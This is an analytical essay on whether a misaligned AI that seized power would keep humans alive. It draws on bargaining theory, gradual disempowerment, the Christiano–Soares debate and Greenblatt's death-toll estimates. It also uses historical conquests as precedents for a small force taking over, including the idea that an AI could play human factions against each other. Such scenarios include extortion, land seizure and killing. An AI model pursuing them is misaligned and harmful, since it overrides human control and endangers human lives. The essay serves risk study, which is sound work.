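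A selfish agent can have good reasons to obey the law. Suppose an AI of roughly human ability wants only to make paperclips. If it steals a factory, people may catch it and switch it off, and then it will make no more paperclips. If the law allows it to own property, it can earn the money for a factory and buy one openly. This reasoning doesn't depend on the AI caring about people, and it applies to a very wide range of other goals.

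Trade works only while people can catch and punish the AI. An AI that expected to profit from a pandemic, and thought it could release the virus secretly, could hardly negotiate, because that would reveal its plan. A stronger AI might announce the plan and demand payment for not carrying it out. People would probably pay, since a pandemic would be worse, and the AI could demand more the following week.

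Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to change the law so that peace pays better. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that under current law humans and AI systems will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Here is an example with invented payoffs, the humans' first:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
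|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, humans get 3 by doing the same and 4 by attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 0 by keeping the peace and 1 by attacking. The AI reasons the same way, so both attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades that benefit both. A right against needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little, according to an earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety*.

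Whether this would work depends on what the winner of a war gets. If an attack brings 4 once and ends all trade, while peace brings 3 every year, a patient agent keeps the peace. But if the winner collects 4 every year, because it now owns the loser's land and machines, attacking is still the better choice. Similarly, Fearon's gunslingers can't learn to cooperate through repeated dealings, because the first betrayal may be fatal. AI systems that own property also grow richer, which could cause the shift in power that makes a deal hard to keep.

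Perhaps the two sides would avoid each other. Humans could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but swimmers find it easier to stay out of the way. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents when they are near the monkeys. Greater ability makes it easier to kill a rival, but also easier to avoid it or cooperate with it. So we can't conclude that an agent would find killing us the best option just because it *could* kill us.

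That seems right, but it doesn't show that peace is likely either. Most pairs of species get along because they want different things or live in different places. A powerful agent that started on Earth would be in the same place as us and might want the same land and energy. Even if the agent could easily avoid us, that wouldn't help us much if it gained by using the land we live on.

### What could we offer?

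Trade is safer than theft only if people have something to offer. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, a result economists call *comparative advantage*.

Suppose a robot can produce 100 designs or 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 5 repairs. The robot is a hundred times better at designs but only ten times better at repairs, and it could produce 2 designs in the time it takes to do one repair. Both gain if the robot gives the person 1 design for each repair. In an hour, the person does 5 repairs and gets 5 designs, instead of the 1 they could have made alone. The robot gives up 5 designs instead of the 10 it would forgo by doing the repairs itself.

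This doesn't guarantee that the person can live on what she earns. If running the robot for an hour costs a dollar, it can make the 5 repairs she makes in an hour for ten cents, so nobody will pay her more than ten cents an hour. She would earn at most a dollar in a ten-hour day. If food for a day costs three dollars, she will starve even though the trade benefits both sides.

Robots might also make food much cheaper, which would help, but growing food takes land. Suppose a field can grow three dollars' worth of food a day or hold solar panels that earn fifty. An owner who only wants money will install the panels, and food prices will rise as more owners do the same. People who own fields could become rich from this, as long as the law still protected their ownership, but people with only their labour to sell would struggle to afford food.

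The argument from comparative advantage also leaves out theft, because it only compares trading with not trading. The robot might gain five designs an hour by trading with the person and much more by taking her field.

Katja Grace argues in her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* that we don't trade with ants because we can't explain to them what we want. She is responding to people who often cite ants as a reason to doubt that AI would trade with us. Ants could do plenty of useful work for us, such as cleaning inside narrow pipes or spying unnoticed, and we could pay them in food. We can't get this work by force, since killing the ants would gain us very little. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so they could make deals that humans and ants can't.

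Grace is right that the ants' weakness isn't the whole explanation. But a much slower partner can be inconvenient to deal with even when the two sides can talk. An AI might find it quicker to build a small robot than to explain a job to a person, wait for her to do it and check the result. We also take land from ants without negotiating when we build a house, and we might still build it if they could object.

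### Too weak to rule us, or too strong to bother

Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the middle range of power, where an agent can overpower people but still needs or fears them. If such a zone exists and AI abilities grow gradually, AI systems may pass through it. Bales points out that domination might then last only until they left the zone.

Even inside the zone, trade might serve an AI better than force. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, and people could use other AI systems against it or ally with its rivals. Bales notes that countries often get the benefit of one another's labour more cheaply by trade than by war, and that trade can give them more to lose from war. He cites research suggesting that trade deters war more reliably between two countries than among many, because a country with several trading partners depends less on each. Trade can also become a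 means of control, as critics say of some powerful countries' lending and investment abroad.

The zone applies only to ruling people, so an agent outside it may still take their land or energy. Bargaining therefore protects people best against an agent that needs them or would lose something by fighting them, and both conditions may stop holding as the agent grows stronger.

### Losing power without a fight

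People might also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work, taxes and cooperation. People also influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but the systems' dependence on people is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

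For more than a century, about 60% of national income in the United States has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money because companies need their work, and their spending gives companies a reason to make what they want. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, a firm that kept its human staff could lose out to one that replaced them. Wages would then give people little influence over what the economy produced.

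Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and police officers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Automating the police would remove another limit on the government's power, since soldiers and police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture could also come to depend less on people. A belief that ruined the people who held it used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep passing it to each other.

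One remedy is to tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes people dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. The arrangement might work for a long time, but people would have less power to object if the government cut the payments.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs and may not survive, perhaps because AI-run businesses have outbid them for land and energy. Both can happen without any AI wanting power or disobeying its owner.

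One objection is that needing people has never been enough to make institutions treat them well. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved. Dependence protects people mainly when they can withhold what others need, for example by striking. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things to people they relied on, but think that societies which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI does the work instead, societies could neglect those needs without collapsing.

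The evidence from oil states is also mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while earning a great deal from it, so strong institutions may be able to survive when a state no longer depends on taxpayers. But Norway still relied on human officials, soldiers and workers, and an automated state might not.

If each AI system did what its user wanted, people could also tell their systems to protect human influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because users compete. A company or country might prefer that everyone keep humans in charge, but still hand more decisions to AI for fear that its rivals would do so first. Agreements between countries might solve this, and slow change would leave more time to reach them, but Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

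AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes a similar worry, that as AI systems get better at making decisions, people will hand more decisions over to them until people no longer control the future. The page also gives the objection that people generally haven't been disempowered by owning software that far outperforms them, even when it makes many decisions for them. For example, a driver who follows her satnav still chooses where to go.

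That is reassuring as long as people can tell whether the software is taking them where they want to go. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares people training much smarter systems to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company. He has to choose an adult to run it from many applicants, with no adult he trusts to advise him. Interviews and trial periods won't show him which applicants care about his interests and which only seem to.

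## Would a slight concern for humans be enough to keep us alive?

An agent that neither needs nor fears people has no selfish reason to keep them alive, so their survival may depend on whether it cares about them. Slight concern might be enough if Christiano is right that the agent would gain almost nothing by killing them. He argued this in 2023 in comments on two of Soares's posts. Soares accepted that a trillionth of an AI's resources could give people a decent future, but doubted that an AI would use even that much on what people actually want.

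### The price of sparing us

Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing us, mostly by avoiding delay. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill a great many people as a by-product. He guesses that keeping Earth habitable would slow it down by about a month.

A month's delay matters to an agent with plans for other galaxies, because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Suppose, for illustration, that the reachable part shrinks steadily to nothing over ten billion years. An agent that sets out a month late then loses about one part in 120 billion of what it could have had.

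The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving Earth's environment intact would take the most resources, though still probably less than a billionth of what the AI has. Moving people into shelters and then boiling the oceans would take less. Scanning people's brains and keeping them only as uploads would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. An AI that cares just enough to choose the option that uses the fewest resources might therefore save people in a way that many of them would hate.

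The size of the solar system doesn't protect us by itself because, as Soares pointed out, an AI can use Earth as well as everything else. Yudkowsky writes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and that an AI collecting all the rest would still do slightly better by taking our share too. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily give any particular stranger $77, but he would have to want to.

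This is a good reply to people who are reassured by the size of the solar system alone, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that he means it only as that. It doesn't address Christiano's argument, which assumes that an AI has some concern for humans and is about how much concern we need to survive. Yudkowsky points out that if an AI did want to keep us alive, the solar system wouldn't have to be large for that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A weak motive would therefore be enough, but the small energy requirement doesn't give an AI that motive.

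### Would a powerful AI care at all?

Christiano expects such a motive because of how people behave. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and he thinks most societies would willingly spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He guesses that we would collectively devote more than a millionth of our resources to the wishes of whatever weaker creatures exist. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that AI systems will care a million times less.

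He also expects most minds to have many messy preferences instead of a single tidy goal, which gives concern for others many chances to appear. If a mind had a thousand independent preferences, and each had a 0.1% chance of including some respect for weaker creatures, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

These numbers are invented, and treating the chances as independent is a big assumption. If one training process shapes all the preferences, a thousand chances may amount to only a few independent ones. But Christiano adds that a tiny amount of kindness uses almost none of an agent's resources, so evolution and training put little pressure on it to disappear. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and reward the systems for seeming kind.

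In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares warns against assuming that any sufficiently intelligent mind will be benevolent. Many people would like ants, or aliens, to get what they want out of life, but that generous wish is still a human one, and an ant queen won't care about us just because we care about her. Soares would count it as a win if strange, nonhuman minds filled the universe and enjoyed themselves in ways he could barely understand. But he expects AI to produce something bleak unless people work out how to make it care.

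Christiano objected to the suggestion that an AI would have no benevolence at all, though he accepted that benevolence isn't automatic. Soares answered that even humans may lack the kind of concern Christiano has in mind. He wrote that he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understand friendship. The fish might regard that as no better than death. An AI that cared a little about people might likewise prefer to turn them into something it liked more. Christiano replied that most people who tried to help a creature and saw that it hated the help would try something else.

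Oliver Habryka, who joined the exchange, doubted that concern for existing creatures would survive a long period of reflection. People once cared deeply about keeping the gods happy, and they stopped because they came to see the world differently, without feeling any crueller. A much more intelligent AI might come to see "what humans want" as a similarly confused idea.

Both sides conceded something. Christiano found one argument for pessimism compelling: evolution shaped our kindness while our ancestors were fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. He thinks kindness would eventually disappear if training often made it a serious liability. He could see the chance that an AI has slight concern for humans falling to 50% or somewhat lower, but not to almost nothing. Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people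 around and warp them instead of killing them. He had written in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and still care once it is extremely capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

Christiano has the stronger argument about how confident we should be. One example of a kind species is weak evidence that AI systems will be kind, but it is enough to make a probability near zero hard to defend. The argument from messy preferences should apply at least as well to extraterrestrials, whose minds would probably have evolved, as ours did.

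### Concern of the wrong kind

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They then list ways this could go wrong:

- The AI grants every wish that fits within a small budget, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction.
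- It holds people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all animals as people, and so builds a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them.
- It moves everyone into a simulated world and leaves them there, and the first people to master the system rule as dictators until the stars burn out.

An AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for us. People who love nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that eat their hosts alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also want to change some things about us.

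These examples rest on *value fragility*, the claim that a future shaped by values slightly different from ours would lose most of what we care about. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close could probably get the last value right too. But they use the example to show that an AI with only some of our values might give us nothing we wanted, whereas an AI that gave all of them a little weight would give us a small but good future.

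An AI's weak motives toward humans might also be unkind. A reader of Soares's essay asked why an AI that gave a trillionth of the weight in its values to protecting weak agents wouldn't give another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano thinks training is much less likely than evolution to produce spite, because spite would bring an AI little benefit during training.

If Anyone Builds It presents its list as illustrations rather than predictions, and we can't use it to estimate how likely a bad version of concern is. The examples are also more worrying for people's quality of life than for their survival, since in several of them humanity survives the AI's first interpretation of what people want. An AI that asked people what they wanted and took the answer seriously would avoid most of these mistakes. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Soares is about whether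 slight concern would take that form.

### A small weight may not buy a small share

Readers of Greenblatt's notes raised a different objection. A billionth of the reachable universe might still be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. An AI could prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, and still prefer the galaxy to keeping humans alive.

Suppose an agent can reach a billion galaxies and sparing humanity costs it one of them. Let g be the number of galaxies it uses for its other purposes, and let h be 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't. One kind of agent maximises

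g + w × h

where w is the value it places on our survival, measured in galaxies. If w is a thousandth, the agent kills us, because it would lose a galaxy to gain a thousandth of one. Being richer doesn't make it more generous. Since the price of delay is a fraction of everything the agent could reach, a larger universe actually makes sparing us more expensive.

Another kind of agent devotes a fixed share of its resources to people, however much it has. If that share is a millionth and the agent controls a billion galaxies, it sets aside a thousand galaxies for people and needs only one to provide for them. This agent spares humans and the first does not, although both care slightly about them in an ordinary sense.

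Greenblatt replied that by a small motive he means a willingness to make the sacrifice needed to keep humans alive, so the first agent doesn't have one. He agreed that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the creatures that were using it first. But he doubts that minds are usually like that, since even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

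That seems right about people. It doesn't undermine his reasoning, but he has to make the stronger assumption that the AI has something like our reluctance to kill for gain, not just a mild preference for our company.

### Putting numbers on it

Greenblatt also estimates how many people would die in an AI takeover. These figures are his judgements, because nobody has observed a takeover, and he calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The estimates are still useful for seeing which beliefs lead to which conclusions.

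His estimate assumes that *misaligned* AI systems, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, have seized effectively all power without people's consent. By extinction he means that this takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone into an entirely different person. He also counts it as death if an AI uploads people against their will, unless they would be content with it on reflection.

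He begins with the danger from industrial expansion:

1. The AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive: about 85%.
2. Such a motive fails to be enough: about 20%. The chance that it exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than this, giving people's survival more than a thousandth of its total concern. That lowers the failure rate in step 2 to about 15%.
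4. The AI might not want to expand quickly at all, which improves people's chances a little further.

He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

An impatient AI might not act on a slight concern for humans, because a month's delay would lose it far more than a billionth of what it wants. Several AI systems might also be racing one another, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Over many generations of AI systems, competition could eliminate the concern, since caring about humans doesn't help a system win. Finally, an AI might neglect its concern because it is such a low priority. People and organisations are bad at acting on their smallest priorities, even those that take little effort.

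Greenblatt gives less weight to the possibility that AI systems will actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. He puts the chance of many deaths from this cause at 8% and of extinction at 4%. He considers the takeover itself more dangerous. If industrial expansion doesn't wipe people out, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. A weaker AI might kill more people than a stronger one, because it would have more trouble securing its position while people were alive.

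Adding 15, 4 and 5 gives roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die from all causes together. The expected share of people who die is therefore

25% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

or about half. Christiano also gives about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions, but Greenblatt took part in the 2023 exchange, so the two figures are hardly independent.

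The table shows what happens when one input changes. The rows after the first are rough recalculations that assume an AI with no motive to spare people kills everyone, as Greenblatt more or less believes.

| Change | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own figures | About 25% | About 50% |
| A motive to spare people is 50% likely, not 85% | About 55% | About 70% |
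| A motive to spare people is 12% likely | About 90% | Over 90% |
| Extinction from an active wish to kill is 8% likely, not 4% | Just under 30% | About 55% |
| Where humanity survives, 80% of people die, not 35% | About 25% | About 85% |

The risk of extinction depends most on how likely an AI is to have a motive to spare people. A figure of 12% for that likelihood isn't extreme, since one reader of the notes put it at 10 to 15% at most. He reasoned that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people in the right way, it probably wouldn't have taken over.

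Greenblatt's 85% also includes the possibility that somebody else pays the AI to spare us, which he guesses accounts for about 60% of his hope that it would care. The payment might come from aliens the AI meets later, or from a civilisation it never meets. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that any civilisation that builds a trustworthy AI should run convincing simulations of worlds like ours and give ten real planets to each simulated AI that spares its humans. By sparing us, an AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation would risk one planet for a chance of ten. If it wanted only planets, it should spare us whenever it thought the chance of being in such a simulation was above one in eleven. Soares objects that successful civilisations may be too rare to fund the payments, or may prefer to use their planets for something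 else. Matolcsi answers that he would pay out of his own share. The idea is a very speculative basis for so much of the 85%.

How many people would die during the takeover is just as uncertain. Greenblatt was partly persuaded by the observation that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI might not. He replied that governments living off mineral wealth also need few of their citizens, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response while an AI was still gaining power.

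### Few deaths or nearly everyone?

Another reader, Levin, puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%. He gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills somewhere between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these three cover futures without a takeover as well. They fit the 89% if nearly every takeover falls in the first two groups and about half of people die in the second:

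(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

If so, Levin's hopeful futures are mostly ones in which AI never takes over, and he expects very few merciful takeovers.

He thinks partial destruction is unlikely because people faced with boiling oceans would fight back, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He loosely compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also warns against assuming that an AI would be rational. Today's systems often misbehave erratically, and an unstable AI might try to kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

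The point about resistance is strongest while people can still resist. In Greenblatt's scenario, industrial expansion comes after the AI has secured its power, when it could move people into shelters whether they fought or not. Disasters can also have intermediate death tolls. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and an AI that used a disease to seize power might have no need to hunt down the survivors. But Levin is right that any estimate built around an average has a real weakness. An expected toll of half of humanity could mean that half of us die in every takeover, or that everyone dies in half of them.

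People who survive a takeover would still have effectively no power, by definition. Soares compares them to zoo animals. Greenblatt expects a takeover to make the wider future much worse even if people survive, and Christiano calls handing over control a serious and irreversible decision that would probably be a mistake.

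## What happened when stronger human societies met weaker ones?

Greenblatt relied partly on coups when guessing that most people would live through the takeover itself. In a coup, the winners already belong to the society they seize. Foreign conquest may be a closer comparison, because the two sides are strangers who want different things. Coups and conquests are each a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Coups suggest that a small share of people would die, but the European conquest of the Americas suggests that most would. The conquerors' weapons caused only part of the deaths in the Americas.

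### How a few hundred men took an empire

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three early sixteenth-century conquests to argue that a small force can take over a large society without an overwhelming technological advantage.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. On his way to its capital, Tenochtitlan, he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him warily, and Cortés took him hostage in his own palace. When the city rose against the Spaniards in 1520, they fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so roughly 99% of the army that took Tenochtitlan was native.

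Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor, Atahualpa, that he came in peace, then ambushed him, killed his attendants and took him hostage. For months Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa. After murdering him, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals to take Cuzco, and the Spaniards went on ruling through puppet rulers. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco.

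Afonso de Albuquerque aimed to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of the states he fought had more cannons than he did. He too relied on local allies.

Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains these victories. If Cortés had given all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy because, unlike their victims, they had done this sort of thing before. An AI might therefore take over with only a moderate advantage. It could advise one human faction against another and end up in charge of the winners.

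He wrote the essay from Wikipedia articles and said so. His numbers for the Europeans are fairly accurate. Bernal Díaz, who marched with Cortés, counted 508 soldiers, about a hundred sailors and 16 horses, and historians also put Pizarro's force at 168. The numbers for the native armies are much less reliable, since they come largely from Spaniards who had reason to exaggerate, and some historians think Tenochtitlan had far fewer than the 200,000 inhabitants he cites. Albuquerque was also less successful than the essay says. It has him completing his plan by 1513, but that year Albuquerque attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and failed to take it. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515.

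The essay probably understates the invaders' military advantage. Armies in Europe and Asia had long used steel weapons, horses and disciplined formations, but nobody in the Americas had fought against them before the invaders arrived. In the Indian Ocean, few local ships could survive a fight with a Portuguese warship.

The three cases also leave out failures. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them came back. The Mapuche of southern Chile kept most of their land for more than three centuries after the Spaniards first attacked them. Centralised empires may have been easier to conquer than scattered peoples, because whoever held the emperor could give orders through existing officials. Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", which the evidence supports.

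The Spaniards' allies had sensible reasons to join them. They knew the Aztecs as oppressors, and a few hundred foreigners looked like useful help. Once the Aztecs had fallen, the Spaniards broke the treaties they had signed and took control of the whole region, an example of the commitment problem. The people of Tlaxcala, who had sheltered Cortés after his retreat, fared better than some other allies. They kept their own local government and some privileges under Spanish rule, but they still lost their independence.

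### The argument about disease

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that the Americas fell because of disease. Old World infections killed people who had never been exposed to them, and often spread ahead of the invaders. Smallpox, or something like it, probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir a few years before Pizarro arrived. Two of his other sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. On this account, the conquests show little about what a small advantage in weapons and cunning can do.

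Kokotajlo accepted part of the objection and added the caveat that small forces can win such victories "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later read three long history books on the subject, then withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims had been correct.

The timing in Mexico supports him. By the time smallpox reached the mainland in 1520, Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage and found his most important allies, and the epidemic killed warriors on both sides. No plague helped Albuquerque. Even a terrible epidemic leaves a small force heavily outnumbered. If invaders face ten thousand people for each of their own and 90% of the defenders die, each invader still faces a thousand.

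But that arithmetic only counts people. An epidemic also kills commanders and officials, takes healthy people from their work to nurse the sick, and leaves fields unplanted. The epidemic in Tenochtitlan killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, months before the final siege. A country that has lost nine-tenths of its people may keep much less than a tenth of its ability to organise a defence.

Evidence from the rest of the world also gives the critics some support. Albuquerque captured ports but no empires. In West Africa, where malaria killed many Europeans, they mostly stayed on the coast until the nineteenth century. Small forces conquered large inland states most quickly where disease hurt their opponents more, so the caveat seems worth keeping. But it offers little reassurance about AI, because civil wars and epidemics are fairly common, and a capable agent could wait for one or start one.

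### How the losers fared

The population of the Americas collapsed after Europeans arrived, though a conquest can change who rules a people without killing many of them. Koch, Brierley and colleagues combined 119 published regional estimates in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (2019) and concluded that about 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. Over the next century the population fell by about 90%, to roughly 6 million.

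Nobody counted the population of the Americas before the epidemics, so researchers estimate it from tribute records, army sizes, baptisms and the remains of houses. Koch and colleagues combined the regional estimates in every possible way without judging which were better, and the middle half of the results runs from 44.8 to 78.2 million. That range mostly reflects disagreement among scholars. An often-quoted older estimate is about 40 million, and the highest is 112 million. Two earlier reconstructions put the decline at 65% and 76%.

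DNA provides a partial check on the population estimates. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* reports that the *effective population size* of native groups fell by about 90% on average over the last twenty generations. The fall was about 59% on the Pacific coast and over 99% among some Mexican groups. Effective population size is an estimate of how large an idealised breeding population would have to be to show the same genetic variation, and it can fall when a group becomes isolated as well as when people die. The match with the other 90% figure may therefore be partly a coincidence, but the genetic evidence still points to a catastrophe.

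Scholars disagree about why native populations collapsed after Europeans colonized the Americas. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* contrasts two explanations. The more widely accepted "virgin soil" hypothesis is that native people were innately more susceptible to the new diseases. The "Black Legend" hypothesis attributes the decline to disease combined with war, killings, poor sanitation and falling birth rates. The two are hard to separate, because a family that has lost its fields and works in a mine is more likely to die of measles. If the virgin soil hypothesis is right, even friendly visitors would have killed millions, whereas more of the deaths depended on how the newcomers behaved if the Black Legend hypothesis is right.

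The effects of contact are better documented in the Amazon, because first contacts there continued into recent decades and censuses recorded what followed. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) reports that European colonisation wiped out about three-quarters of the known indigenous societies in Brazil. The paper studies the 238 contacted societies that remain.

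All of these had suffered a crash. Where early estimates exist, the populations had been 5.5 times larger on average before sustained peaceful contact than at the time of contact. In another group of 24 populations with good records, numbers fell by a further 43% on average afterwards. Putting the two together gives a rough idea of the whole loss:

0.57 / 5.5 ≈ 10%

So a typical society that survived may have shrunk to about a tenth of its earlier size. Most were growing again within ten years of contact, at around 4% a year. At that rate, a population recovers from a 90% loss in just under 60 years.

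Some of this growth came from migration and from groups merging. The recovery was also measured only in societies that survived, and very small ones often don't. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, a society of two people at contact had a 98% chance of dying out within a century, while one of more than 500 had almost none. Hamilton and colleagues also warn that recovery depends on people keeping enough land to live on.

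Contact seems to become less deadly as a society gains experience of it. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, collected records of 117 epidemics between 1875 and 2008. Death rates fell over that period. Independently of that trend, they also fell the longer a society had been in peaceful contact with outsiders.

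### Richer islands, different islanders

Some economists have found that colonial rule made places richer in the long run. Feyrer and Sacerdote (2006), in *Colonialism and Modern Income*, compared 80 islands and found that each extra century as a colony is associated with about 50% more income per person today. (They report 41%, which is the change in the logarithm of income.) Islands with a longer colonial history also have lower infant mortality. The published 2009 version keeps the main result.

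Europeans might have colonised the most promising islands first. To account for this, the researchers used wind patterns. Sailing ships needed steady winds, so Spain settled Guam, which lay on the route from Mexico to the Philippines, and mostly ignored Pohnpei, where the air was calm. Wind should have little direct effect on incomes now that ships have engines. When the researchers used only the differences in colonial history that wind could explain, they got almost the same result.

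The benefit to modern income comes entirely from colonial years after 1700. The researchers suggest that the earlier years did more harm than good once the deaths are counted. Spanish colonists enslaved the Taíno of Puerto Rico, whose numbers fell from an estimated 60,000 to 1,500 by 1530. On Guam, the number of Chamorros without foreign ancestry fell from 12,000 in 1668 to 1,576 in 1742.

The income figures leave these people out. Feyrer and Sacerdote say that they measure the living standards of people alive now, and that islanders may have lost more since first contact than their descendants have gained. All of the 80 islands except Tonga became colonies at some point, so the study mostly compares longer colonial rule with shorter rule. It can't show how the islands would have done if Europeans had traded with them without ruling them.

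Average income on an island can rise because its people prosper or because richer people replace them. A forecast that AI will make the world much richer should also be checked for who gets richer, since an economy run by and for machines could grow fast and look just as healthy in the statistics.

### Who kept their independence?

Some weaker societies did much better. When Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay in 1853 to make Japan open its ports to American ships, Dutch traders had already warned the Japanese government that he was coming. Japan accepted humiliating treaties, overthrew its own government in 1868 and copied foreign armies, schools and factories. It beat Russia in the war of 1904–05, which Russia's leaders had been sure they would win.

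Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Its kings reformed the government, signed unfavourable trade treaties and gave up territory to both empires. The empires found it convenient to leave an independent country between them. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896 with an army several times larger than the invaders'. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas and occupied the country until 1941.

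Tasmania had several thousand Aboriginal people when British settlers arrived in 1803. Disease and a long, brutal conflict with the settlers, who wanted grassland for sheep, killed nearly all of them. The government moved most of the survivors to a settlement on Flinders Island, where only 47 people remained by 1847. Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from the few who survived, many through women who lived with seal hunters.

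The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a law against killing. When about 900 Māori landed in 1835, the Moriori met and decided to keep the law and offer to share the islands. The Māori killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. The Moriori population fell from about 1,700 to 101 in 1862. The two peoples had common ancestors and related languages, and the invaders had little technological advantage beyond some guns.

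| Weaker society | What the stronger side mainly wanted | Chance to adapt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Trade | Warning in advance, then years of reform | Stayed independent and became a great power |
| Siam | Trade and border territory | Decades | Stayed independent but lost land |
| Ethiopia | A colony | Years of buying arms | Won in 1896, then lost in 1936 and recovered in 1941 |
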